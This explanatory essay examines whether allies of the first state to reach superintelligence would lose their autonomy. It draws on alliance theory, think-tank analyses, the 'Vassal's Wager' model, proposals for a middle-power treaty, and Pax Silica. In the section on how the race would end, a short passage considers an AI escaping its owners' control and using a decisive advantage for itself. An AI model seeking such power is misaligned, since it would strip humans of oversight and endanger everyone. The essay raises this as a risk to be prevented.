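# Would Allies of the First Superintelligent State Become Dependent on It?

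## What an AI umbrella would be

An AI umbrella is protection that a state with far superior artificial intelligence extends to its allies against threats they could not meet alone, in return for some of their autonomy. The term alludes to the nuclear umbrella, the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. No state offers an AI umbrella in this full sense today. But if one state reaches superintelligent AI well before the rest, its allies may come to need one, and may find it hard to refuse whatever their protector asks. Most writers expect the protector to be the United States, but the reasoning would apply equally to China or anyone else who got there first.

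Some years from now, an attacker could target Japan's hospitals, ports and power grid with AI that finds new software flaws faster than any Japanese team can repair them, while drones guided by similar AI circle an outlying island. If Japan's best AI could not keep up but America's could, Washington might agree to help and also ask for something, such as a longer lease on a base or an end to sales of chipmaking equipment to some third country. Even if nobody made a threat, Japan's ministers could work out what the following week would look like without the help.

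Parts of this scene already exist. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, saying that it could find and exploit undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let 12 partners, most of them American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations use it to secure their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, and the EU was offered it after talks. Most other governments had no access, according to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House. By July, The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* described Washington as deciding which allies could use such models.

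Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the White House now rates partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that a future protector might want more in return for protection, such as land, a military base or a resource. This is still far from an umbrella, and experts disagree about how dangerous the new hacking tools are. But one government already controls access to a defensive tool that its allies want and cannot build.

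### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches humans across a wide range of work. Many of the relevant authors write about AGI but have much the same concerns. In September 2026 President Trump relabelled artificial intelligence as "Super Intelligence" (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*), so an American official who offers an ally "super intelligence" may mean any AI, including a chatbot.

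A lead in the stricter kind of superintelligence would matter most if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, enough for its holder to prevail over all other actors combined. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries, adds that the holder could sustain its position indefinitely. The paper calls what foreign governments fear "trampling," meaning the use of such an advantage against their country's survival.

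A middle power is an advanced economy with real influence but no realistic prospect of leading in AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the larger EU states are the usual examples. They are unlikely to lead partly because they have much less computing power than the United States and China. In May 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models. China had 15 per cent, and all other countries combined had about 10 per cent.

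Extended deterrence is a threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally. The standard example is the American nuclear umbrella, which covers more than 30 countries according to The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken*. Global Security Review's *The Nuclear Umbrella* describes a broader commitment to defend allies against strategic threats in general, with nuclear weapons among the means. Allies can never be quite sure that the protector would keep its promise, because doing so would mean running a terrible risk on their behalf.

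That doubt is half of a problem that the political scientist Glenn Snyder analysed in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Allies fear abandonment, which is being left undefended, and entrapment, which is being drawn into a partner's conflicts. Snyder credited both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum, who had used them three years earlier. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. An ally that backs its protector in everything is harder to abandon but easier to drag into a war, and keeping its distance has the reverse effect. Snyder also observed that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally than a firm one does, so a protector that wants concessions has a motive to stay vague.

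Both fears readily apply to AI. The protector might abandon an ally by cutting off its access to the AI. Entrapment might begin when an ally hosts a data centre, since a country that houses its protector's most important computers becomes a target in any war over them.

### Three ways to protect an ally

A protector can defend an ally directly, lend the ally its AI, or threaten whoever attacks. These options differ a good deal in what they leave the ally with if things go wrong.

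In one arrangement, the protector runs the ally's defenses itself. Its AI watches the ally's networks, fixes flaws as it finds them and directs the interceptors when drones arrive. The ally supplies territory, data and access. This arrangement might well work best, but it is also the most intrusive, because software with enough access to repair a power grid's control system also has enough access to disable it. If the protector leaves, the ally has only the forces it maintained in the meantime, and its staff will not have learned to run the defenses themselves.

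Lending leaves the ally with more ability of its own, because its people run the models, decide what to protect first and get better with practice. How much of that ability it would keep in a quarrel with the protector depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the protector's servers, the protector can end access within hours. American allies experienced a mild version of this in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. The ally is safer with its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run it. That copy will keep working unless the protector has built in a way to disable it, but a two-year-old model may not protect the ally well against attackers with newer AI.

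An ally could own every AI model it uses and still lose access to the information those models work from. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* reports that Planet Labs, an American satellite company, announced it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request.

Deterrence by threat requires the least from the ally. The protector installs nothing, and the ally keeps its own forces, networks and staff. But the ally has no say in whether the protector keeps its word. Threats also work only against someone who can be deterred. A promise of retaliation would not have prevented the accidental spread of the 2017 computer worm that Chatham House describes. The worm disrupted hospitals across England and reached more than 200,000 systems worldwide before a young researcher found its kill switch.

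The nuclear umbrella works mainly by threat, which suits a weapon that few states own and that is very hard to stop in flight. AI-enabled attacks could come from criminals or from states that hide their involvement, and both are harder to deter with threats. An AI umbrella would therefore have to rely far more on defending allies and lending them AI, which require access to the allies' own systems. This is a reason to expect allies to lose more autonomy than they did under the nuclear umbrella, even if the protector's lead were fairly modest.

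### Dependence and lost agency

We can judge how much autonomy an ally has kept by whether it can refuse its protector and bear the consequences, leave the arrangement, and defend itself without asking permission. An ally that can do all three has agency, however much help it accepts.

The tests are about what happens in practice, because nearly every ally would pass them on paper. Japan's ministers are legally free to turn down the request about the base, but what matters is what happens to the hospitals afterwards. A right to leave is of little use without an alternative and enough time to switch to it. Brookings warns that data will accumulate inside proprietary systems and that workers will learn skills specific to one platform, so leaving may become harder every year even if the contract never changes. Permission can be restricted legally, for example by a licence that rules out certain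 operations, or technically, for example by training a model to refuse certain tasks.

An ally can also pass one test and fail another. If it has its own copy of a borrowed model, it can fight off an attack without consulting anyone. But it may still be unable to refuse a demand from the state that supplied the model if refusing would mean losing access to the next one.

Writers on AI and alliances often move from saying that an ally needs its protector, which is dependence, to saying that it cannot refuse its protector, which is lost agency, and they leave most of the argument for that step unstated. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) warns that Europe may face a choice between deep dependence on foreign AI systems and economic and strategic marginalisation. But a deeply dependent Europe might still be able to say no. The United Arab Emirates depends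 on American AI technology, but another Chatham House analysis calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and geopolitical position to extract concessions. Brookings makes the same distinction when it urges middle powers to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the arrangement at the far end the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. The paper argues that even if the superpower wins, the middle power has no recourse against anything it then does, including breaches of the middle power's sovereignty. The UAE example does not refute this, because the Emirates bargained with a country that still wants what they have to sell, and a superintelligent protector might not.

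### What the worry requires

Dependence becomes lost agency only if five conditions all hold: the protector's lead is large, the lead lasts, the ally faces threats it cannot meet alone, no rival can supply the protection instead, and the ally has no leverage over the protector.

A large lead here means a lead in usable power, which having the best model does not guarantee. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and that turning it into power could sometimes prove unworkable. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND made a related point in his March 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd the month before. Mitre allowed that AGI might produce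 a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back in kind. But he observed that in military history the ability to adopt a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it first. States better placed to adopt AGI, he said, "could have greatly expanded influence". He did not say that other states would become dependent or lose their agency, a conclusion that requires the remaining steps in the argument.

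Whether the lead would last depends mostly on whether humans or AI do the research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes the usual mechanism, in which the best AI also produces the fastest improvements once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. The paper also acknowledges that if progress stalls before that point, the future becomes much harder to predict. If the lead closed within a year, allies would spend that year anxious but could then choose between protectors.

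An AI umbrella is worth having only if some attacker is strong enough to overwhelm the ally but weak enough for the protector to stop. An ally far behind its protector can still be safe if potential attackers are further behind or if defence takes few resources. If the attacker is a rival state with very good AI, that rival is a second possible supplier, so the protector has no monopoly. The requirement for a serious threat is therefore in tension with the requirement for a monopoly.

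There are ways around this. The attackers might be amateurs or criminals whom AI has made dangerous, which is another of the problems on Mitre's list. They might be a state from which no ally would accept protection, as China would be for Japan. Or the danger might come from the protector itself, in which case the umbrella would start to look like extortion.

For now, China is the only plausible rival to the United States as a supplier. *How can the middle powers avoid getting crushed*, a plan from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calls China "the only other game in town". Brookings notes that Chinese companies also publish models close to the frontier that anyone can run at very low cost. These models help with ordinary uses but would help less against an attacker with better AI.

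Allies look strongest today in the leverage they hold. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography systems, memory chips and materials that American AI depends on, and Forethought adds that Washington needs its allies to beat China. Snyder described a similar relationship in the Cold War, when the European members of NATO depended directly on the United States for their defence, while the United States depended on them indirectly because it had an interest in containing the Soviet Union. It follows that indirect dependence lasts only as long as the contest does, so a protector that had decisively won would need allies much less.

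If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all five would be about a third. But they are linked, because a large and growing lead would also reduce the allies' leverage and leave rival suppliers behind. That is why people who expect such a lead tend to expect the other conditions too.

Different judgements about this chain lead to four views. The first is that allies would become dependents by default. The second is that they would lose autonomy, but the protection would be worth it. The third is that allies can keep enough bargaining power to avoid choosing between autonomy and protection. The fourth is that nuclear weapons would still limit even the leading state, an argument James Fearon discusses in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

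## The view that allies would become dependents by default

The most thorough case for this view is *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens published in December 2025. They ask how governments would behave if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI development, and conclude that middle powers would lose control over their own security even if the superpower they backed won. Allies would become dependents "by default" in that nobody would have to intend it, but governments could still coordinate to avoid it.

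Others have reached similar conclusions. Forethought imagines a United States that produces 99 per cent of world GDP, and expects middle powers to fall far behind unless they act. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. But Amadori and his co-authors trace the whole path from better software to lost sovereignty, so it is easier to see where their argument could fail.

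### How the race would end

The model starts with AI that does AI research. At present, a country's strength in any one technology depends on its engineers, factories, money and luck. Amadori and colleagues argue that once AI has largely taken over AI research, every strategically relevant capability will depend on a single factor, which is how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. They think this makes a fast-moving future easier to forecast than most.

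In this model, a lead grows only if better AI also improves faster in percentage terms. If two countries' AI improved at the same percentage rate, a leader that was twice as capable as its rival would stay twice as capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI scores 2 for research ability and the follower's scores 1, and that each improves every month by 10 per cent times its current score. The leader improves by 20 per cent in the first month and the follower by 10 per cent. After six months the leader is about seven times as capable as the follower. But the gap would stop widening if research ran into diminishing returns, and it could close if the follower stole the leader's AI models.

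Amadori and his co-authors then expect the leader to be able to turn its research advantage into overwhelming military capabilities. Sceptics doubt that this would happen quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports their objection that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

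If governments accept both steps, they have a strong reason to race, because the winner could prevail over everyone else and the runner-up would have no security. Amadori and colleagues therefore expect superpowers to devote heavy state resources to the effort and guard it like a military secret. They see three ways the race could end if AI this powerful proves feasible.

One superpower may win and permanently dominate the rest of the world, or it may build the winning system and lose control of it. An AI able to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage could also use that advantage for itself, and no one would be strong enough to regain control. Amadori and his co-authors expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment in that case. Rendall and his co-authors, using the language of international relations, write that a state with such an advantage could replace anarchy among states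 with hierarchy, but that an AI beyond human control might itself sit at the top.

The remaining possibility is a major war before anyone wins. A government that expects to lose everything in three years may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Amadori and colleagues expect a trailing superpower to attack the leader's AI programme if progress is predictable, or if it can see enough of the programme to know that its own position will get worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that adversaries might risk even nuclear war to avoid a threat to their sovereignty.

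The leader could try to prevent such an attack by hiding its progress, but secrecy is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments might go to war, each believing it would win.

War may be less likely than the model implies. Negele and colleagues note that preventive war has been rare in history, and that leaders may hold back because they dislike risk or would rather negotiate. The race may not be inevitable either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a superpower's own interest under certain conditions. One such condition might be that a government expects to lose control of the winning system, and so has little reason to build it first. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.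 Amadori and colleagues predict a race only if coordination fails, so these points are consistent with their view, but they make the default less certain.

### The Vassal's Wager

Middle powers have few good options in such a race, since no single one can make a superpower stop. Amadori and colleagues consider two partial exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding vital supplies, but the superpowers could probably replace those supplies within a few years. Middle powers with large nuclear arsenals could threaten to use them, but Amadori and colleagues consider such deterrence "exceedingly shaky".

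The remaining option is the Vassal's Wager, which means backing one superpower and hoping for a good outcome. It succeeds only if four things all go right. The table gives an invented probability for each, assuming everything in the rows above it has already happened.

| What must happen | Illustrative chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The patron develops superintelligence first | 60% | 60% |
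| It keeps control of its AI | 80% | 48% |
| It avoids a great war with its rivals | 85% | 41% |
| It then respects the ally's sovereignty | 70% | 29% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.29, so the wager fails about seven times in ten even though each condition is more likely than not. An optimist who gave every condition an 84 per cent chance would still get only roughly even odds.

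The ally can do little to improve these numbers. It might help meet the first condition, that its patron wins, by supplying chipmaking equipment, money or sites for data centres. But this could make the next two conditions harder to meet, because a patron that pulls ahead faster may frighten its rivals into attacking and, in its hurry, may take less care over safety.

Refusing the wager could be just as bad as accepting it, even with only a 29 per cent chance of success. A country that backed neither side would still suffer if a superpower lost control of its AI or started a world war. On the same odds, it would have a 68 per cent chance of escaping both dangers (0.8 × 0.85), and would then need whichever side won to leave it alone. Neutrality would be better than the wager only if the chance of being left alone were above about 42 per cent. This comparison ignores the chance that a victorious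 rival would spare the patron's allies. Japan might reasonably doubt that a victorious China would leave it alone.

But neither option can do better than 68 per cent, because choosing a side does nothing about the dangers of the race itself. This helps explain why Amadori and his co-authors argue for preventing the race rather than choosing a better patron.

### Why winning would still cost an ally its autonomy

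Amadori and colleagues would regard Japan's autonomy as gone even if the wager succeeded and the United States built superintelligence first, controlled it, avoided a war and treated Japan as well as it ever has. In their view, Japan would be sovereign only as long as Washington chose to respect its sovereignty.

Japan would fail all three tests of agency. It could refuse a request only if the United States tolerated the refusal. It could not switch to another protector, since no other country could protect it from the United States. Its own forces might still handle smugglers or a minor attack, but not the United States, the only country that could threaten its existence.

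A patron with a mild government might never make an unwelcome demand, but if its advantage lasted indefinitely, every later government would have to be mild too. A patron with a 99 per cent chance of respecting its ally in any given year would have about a 74 per cent chance of doing so for 30 years in a row, and a 61 per cent chance for 50.

Amadori and his co-authors write in their executive summary that the ally surrenders "most" of its agency, but in a shorter summary they describe a complete loss of autonomy. The milder description seems to fit the years of the race, when allies still have some leverage, and the stronger one fits the period after it is won.

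The stronger claim also assumes that nothing within the patron state would restrain it. American courts, voters or soldiers might object to the mistreatment of an ally, and the patron might find a way to bind itself before it gained superintelligence. If any such restraint still held afterward, allies would have some recourse.

### Makers and takers of AGI

An ally could also lose much of its freedom even if no one wins a race. Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describe an economic route that requires only AGI. Today the supply of human labour limits how fast an economy can grow. If AI could do all the work people do at lower cost, a country could expand its workforce by adding computers. AI could also raise growth further by speeding up research.

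The world might then divide into makers of AGI and takers, who would rely on foreign systems for their growth and have access only on the makers' terms. If German companies ran their engineering, accounting and customer service on American AI, a decision in Washington to restrict that AI would affect Germany much like suddenly losing millions of workers. German ministers would bear this in mind even if the American government never threatened anyone. Brookings treats the export-control order of June 2026 as evidence that the risk is already real.

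*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) describes a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, restrictions on service, poor terms of trade and being denied the best models, but if it limits its use of them to avoid these risks, it may fall further and further behind economically, scientifically and militarily.

How much this matters depends on the gap in growth. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht regards a gap of 3 percentage points as material for jokes about poor Europeans, and a gap of 10 points or more as existential. He does not work through the arithmetic, but it supports him. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 2 per cent a year, the other will be about 1.8 times as large after 20 years if it grows at 5 per cent, and about 6.5 times as large if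 it grows at 12 per cent.

In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that most countries without their own frontier models will, by default, take on all the risks of AI while getting few of its benefits. He also argues that if AI replaces American workers, the American government can tax the AI companies and share out the money, but if American AI replaces French workers, the income moves abroad and France has much less to tax.

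This economic route matters because it could make allies dependent even if no one won the race. Amadori and colleagues consider a future in which AI stops improving before it can automate AI research. They expect middle powers to lose considerable diplomatic leverage in that future if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of the middle powers' economies. They also fear that this weaker AI could upset nuclear deterrence, and that democracies would be especially vulnerable to mass manipulation by persuasive AI.

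However, economic dependence would be less complete than dependence on a state with a decisive strategic advantage. A maker of AGI would still want customers, and it might have competitors. Takers could store older models, regulate foreign suppliers or slow automation to protect jobs. These measures would be costly, but they would leave a taker with some ability to refuse, which the ally of an all-powerful state would not have.

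### How much of this is inevitable

Negele and colleagues qualify their own argument, concluding that neither transformative economic growth nor an upheaval in the military balance "should be accepted as an inevitability".

The paper contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 prediction that AI would add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years with forecasts of growth well over 10 per cent every year in the same period. The disagreement is largely about whether companies and institutions will hold AI back, as they did earlier technologies, or whether AI will be able to replace so much human work that these obstacles matter little. If Acemoglu is right, a taker that lost access to the best AI would suffer an inconvenience rather than a crisis.

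Those who expect a decisive military advantage often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition quickly destroyed the fourth-largest army in the world. Negele and colleagues would be right to treat the analogy with caution, since critics reply that Iraq's army was also badly trained, poorly led, demoralised and without allies. A few wonder weapons have existed (the report's candidates include the tank and stealth technology), but most inventions do not change the military balance overnight.

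This uncertainty weakens the claim that dependence is the default more than it weakens the underlying worry, since an ally can fear explosive growth or unbeatable weapons without being sure of them. But the bleakest conclusions of Amadori and his co-authors depend on AI research speeding itself up and the results quickly becoming usable power. Readers who think that unlikely have reason to expect a milder form of dependence, closer to the relationship between makers and takers.

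### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Amadori and his co-authors conclude that middle powers should jointly prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. In a follow-up paper they propose an agreement that could begin without American or Chinese consent.

Instead of designing the inspections themselves, they point to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The MIRI draft would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. It calls for the United States and China to lead. The middle-power agreement is meant for a world in which neither will lead, and it aims to push both into such a system.

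The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Countries could therefore sign early without having to confront a superpower while the coalition was still weak. The population requirement looks harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have more than a fifth of world GDP but only about 9 per cent of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil, and those countries are not under American military protection.

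Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider moved on to more dangerous research, members would together tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would set out the red lines and penalties in advance. Acting together would also make it harder for a superpower to punish one member as an example to the rest. In extreme cases, members could treat such dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

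*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a related proposal for a European coalition with open membership, favors thresholds that are ambiguous but justifiable. Clear red lines make a threat more believable, but they show a superpower exactly how far it can go.

Amadori and his co-authors hope that the coalition would keep growing because each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually one superpower might see that it could seriously damage its rival by joining, and the rival would then face isolation unless it joined too. MIRI similarly argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption, provided that its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But a coalition without the United States or China would lack most of the world's AI computing power, and therefore much of what MIRI says members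 must control.

### Whether middle powers could enforce it

The obvious objection is that middle powers are too weak. In an online exchange with Amadori, one critic argued that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. The critic added that Washington could pressure members one at a time and make leaving attractive to each.

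Leicht accepts that the proposal is honest about what it would take to stop a superpower, and regards those requirements as the best evidence that it cannot be done. Members would have to commit everything to the plan with no way to back out, and whoever defected first would gain large rewards. Leicht also doubts that governments short of money and worried about their own standing would spend their limited leverage on a global mission. The plan could make the United States less willing to consider AI safety if Americans saw it as a foreign attempt to regulate their economy.

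Countries that already rely on American protection would face a further difficulty, because they would be imposing sanctions on the state that defends them and restricting imports of AI that they may need to defend their own networks. This would be hardest for countries that felt seriously threatened, but those countries include some of the most important suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment.

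Amadori concedes much of this. He would be surprised if a coalition formed quickly enough to avoid using any of its penalties, which is why the agreement includes a right to self-defence. He thinks that if time were short, severe economic measures could at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers strengthened their military deterrence. He suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. Above all, he argues that governments would have to believe in the danger. A country would be difficult to bribe if its leaders thought that even the best outcome of the race would end its independence.

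This reply works much better as a case for acting early, before either superpower believes that victory is close, than as an account of what would happen later. Amadori and his co-authors expect leverage over supplies to last only a few years and consider nuclear threats by middle powers very unreliable, but a coalition formed late would have to depend on both. Their plan therefore needs governments to take great risks while the danger still looks distant.

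According to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*, more than 100 British parliamentarians have backed a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI for binding rules on the most advanced systems. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 Canadian legislators want their government to negotiate an international ban with a "trust but verify" regime. But signing a statement requires little of a legislator, and neither campaign commits a government to sanctions against the United States.

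## The view that protection is worth the loss of autonomy

People who hold this view mostly accept that one state could pull far ahead in AI and that its allies would come to rely on it. They disagree with Amadori and colleagues about how bad that would be. They argue that if some state is going to dominate, it should be a democracy, and that other democracies should help it win and accept its protection. In their view, allies would give up some freedom of action to a friendly state in order to avoid subjection to a hostile one.

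### How its holders put it in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the more forceful case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays whose chapter on geopolitics is titled "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought a lead of one to three years would then be decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

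Aschenbrenner thought it fanciful to hope that a treaty could prevent a race to superintelligence. He argued that nuclear arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated by building a few more gained little. With superintelligence, a state could gain a decisive advantage within months through a secret programme, and each government would expect the others to try. He expected some state to lead, and wanted it to be the United States at the head of an alliance of democracies. Once its victory was clear, the United States would offer to leave its adversaries' internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

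Later that year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy (the "carrot"). Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. As more of the world joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing with it. The optimistic result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

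LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a related plan called Chips for Peace, in which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise get none.

### Why an ally might accept

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a hostile state in the lead would be far worse than a friendly one. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner pointed out that robots would not refuse, and that AI could also watch every citizen for signs of dissent, so a dictator with superintelligence might never fall. He did not claim to know what China's leaders intended, and allowed that they might leave other countries alone. His case also did not depend on Western values being superior. He wrote that he believed in freedom and democracy because he did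 not know what the right values were, so he preferred to trust experiment, competition and the correction of mistakes.

Allies also have to believe that they could not defend themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compares a war between a country with very powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He thinks defensive drones and better cyberdefence would be enough only if the defender had comparably powerful AI. Few allies could build it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) predicts that even the EU will not become a leader in frontier AI.

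Using an ally's AI is also much cheaper than building one. Chatham House considers alignment with a superpower the most rational option for some states that face acute threats or have little technical capacity, because they get the most advanced technology without paying the full cost of developing it. If Estonia could rely on American AI to protect its networks, it could spend money on air defence instead of on a model that would be out of date by the time it was finished.

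Whether protection is worth the loss of autonomy depends partly on how much it reduces the risk of domination by a hostile power. If, to use invented numbers, Estonia has a 20 per cent chance of falling under a hostile power without protection and a 5 per cent chance with it, protection removes 15 percentage points of risk. It is then worth having if losing autonomy would be less than 15 per cent as bad as hostile domination. Many Estonians would probably accept protection on those terms. But if protection cut Portugal's risk from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, it would be worth having only if the Portuguese regarded losing autonomy as less than 3 per cent as bad as domination.

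Defenders of the bargain also disagree on this point with those who describe it as a Vassal's Wager, which the ally loses if the patron fails to respect its sovereignty. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would distinguish a patron that sometimes overrides its allies from a conqueror.

### What members would keep

Amodei would probably object to calling the arrangement a loss of autonomy. In a June 2026 essay, he described a coalition of sovereign states in which each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other by sharing intelligence and producing enough AI-led cyberdefences, drones and computers cleared for classified work for everyone. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it.

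On these terms, an ally would meet the tests of agency fairly well. If Japan had plenty of advanced chips and its own drone factories, it could act in its own defence and survive a quarrel with Washington for some time. But its authority over its own affairs would be limited from the start. It could not sell chipmaking equipment to China, for example, and it might find the coalition hard to leave, because Amodei wants the coalition to make staying outside steadily less attractive. He also does not list the weights of the best models among the things members would share.

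A coalition like this is only one way America could lead. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible futures, drawing on published research and 26 interviews. They chose the futures for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. In one, a coalition of democracies leads together, and in another, "The New '90s", the United States leads alone.

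The New '90s begins with AI that is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. Because wide access would be dangerous, the American government takes direct control of AI development and decides not to spread the technology. Other countries fall more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in using it. America's economy and armed forces grow rapidly, and Washington chooses who can use the most advanced AI and how to distribute its benefits. Pavel and colleagues also assume the United States depends far less on other countries for its AI than in the coalition scenario.

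They present this as a future that empowers the United States, but it is much less attractive to American allies than Amodei's coalition. When AI favours attackers, allies need protection most, but the protector also has the strongest reason to refuse to lend them its models. It would then have to run their defences itself or deter attacks on them by threatening retaliation. And if America no longer needed Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips, allies would have little to offer in return.

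The comparison with the 1990s is also too reassuring. Throughout that decade, Japan and the four largest economies of western Europe together produced more than the United States did. They relied on American forces, but they were rich, technically advanced and necessary to American prosperity. Pavel and colleagues admit that their historical analogies are weak here, and suggest Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution as an alternative. Britain used that lead to project power around the world, including in India and China, where people remember it as domination rather than protection.

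### The Emirates' bargain

The United Arab Emirates has already made a version of this trade. According to Chatham House, it gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and very large investments in infrastructure. It became the first international partner in Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI, and construction of a site in Abu Dhabi was under way by November 2025. Its own investments also strengthen America's dominance in AI.

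Chatham House is right that this is a long way from vassalage. The Emirates chose the arrangement while they still had other options, and America gets something it wants from it every year. The Emirates also host American computers. Amodei notes that a government in this position could in principle seize a data centre and use the AI running there for its own ends, though this would not let it build better models. That possibility gives the host some leverage, but also gives the protector a reason to keep its best systems at home. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build its computing clusters on its own territory and not in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

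The Emirates are the most successful example of alignment with the United States so far, but a leading advocate of American dominance would have prevented their deal. Few other allies could copy it, because few have as much spare money and energy. The Emirates also bought only access to technology, which is just part of what a security umbrella would have to provide.

### Pax Silica

Many more countries have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE signed next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). By May there were 15 signatories, including India, the Philippines, Sweden and Norway, according to Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026). Taiwan, which everyone else depends on for advanced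 chips, was a partner but had not signed. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June (Brussels Report, 2026), and the Washington think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

Signatories of Pax Silica promise to work together on everything from minerals and energy to chips, computing and software. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* summarises the commitments as joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technology. But Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* describes the text as a declaration of intent, not a binding treaty.

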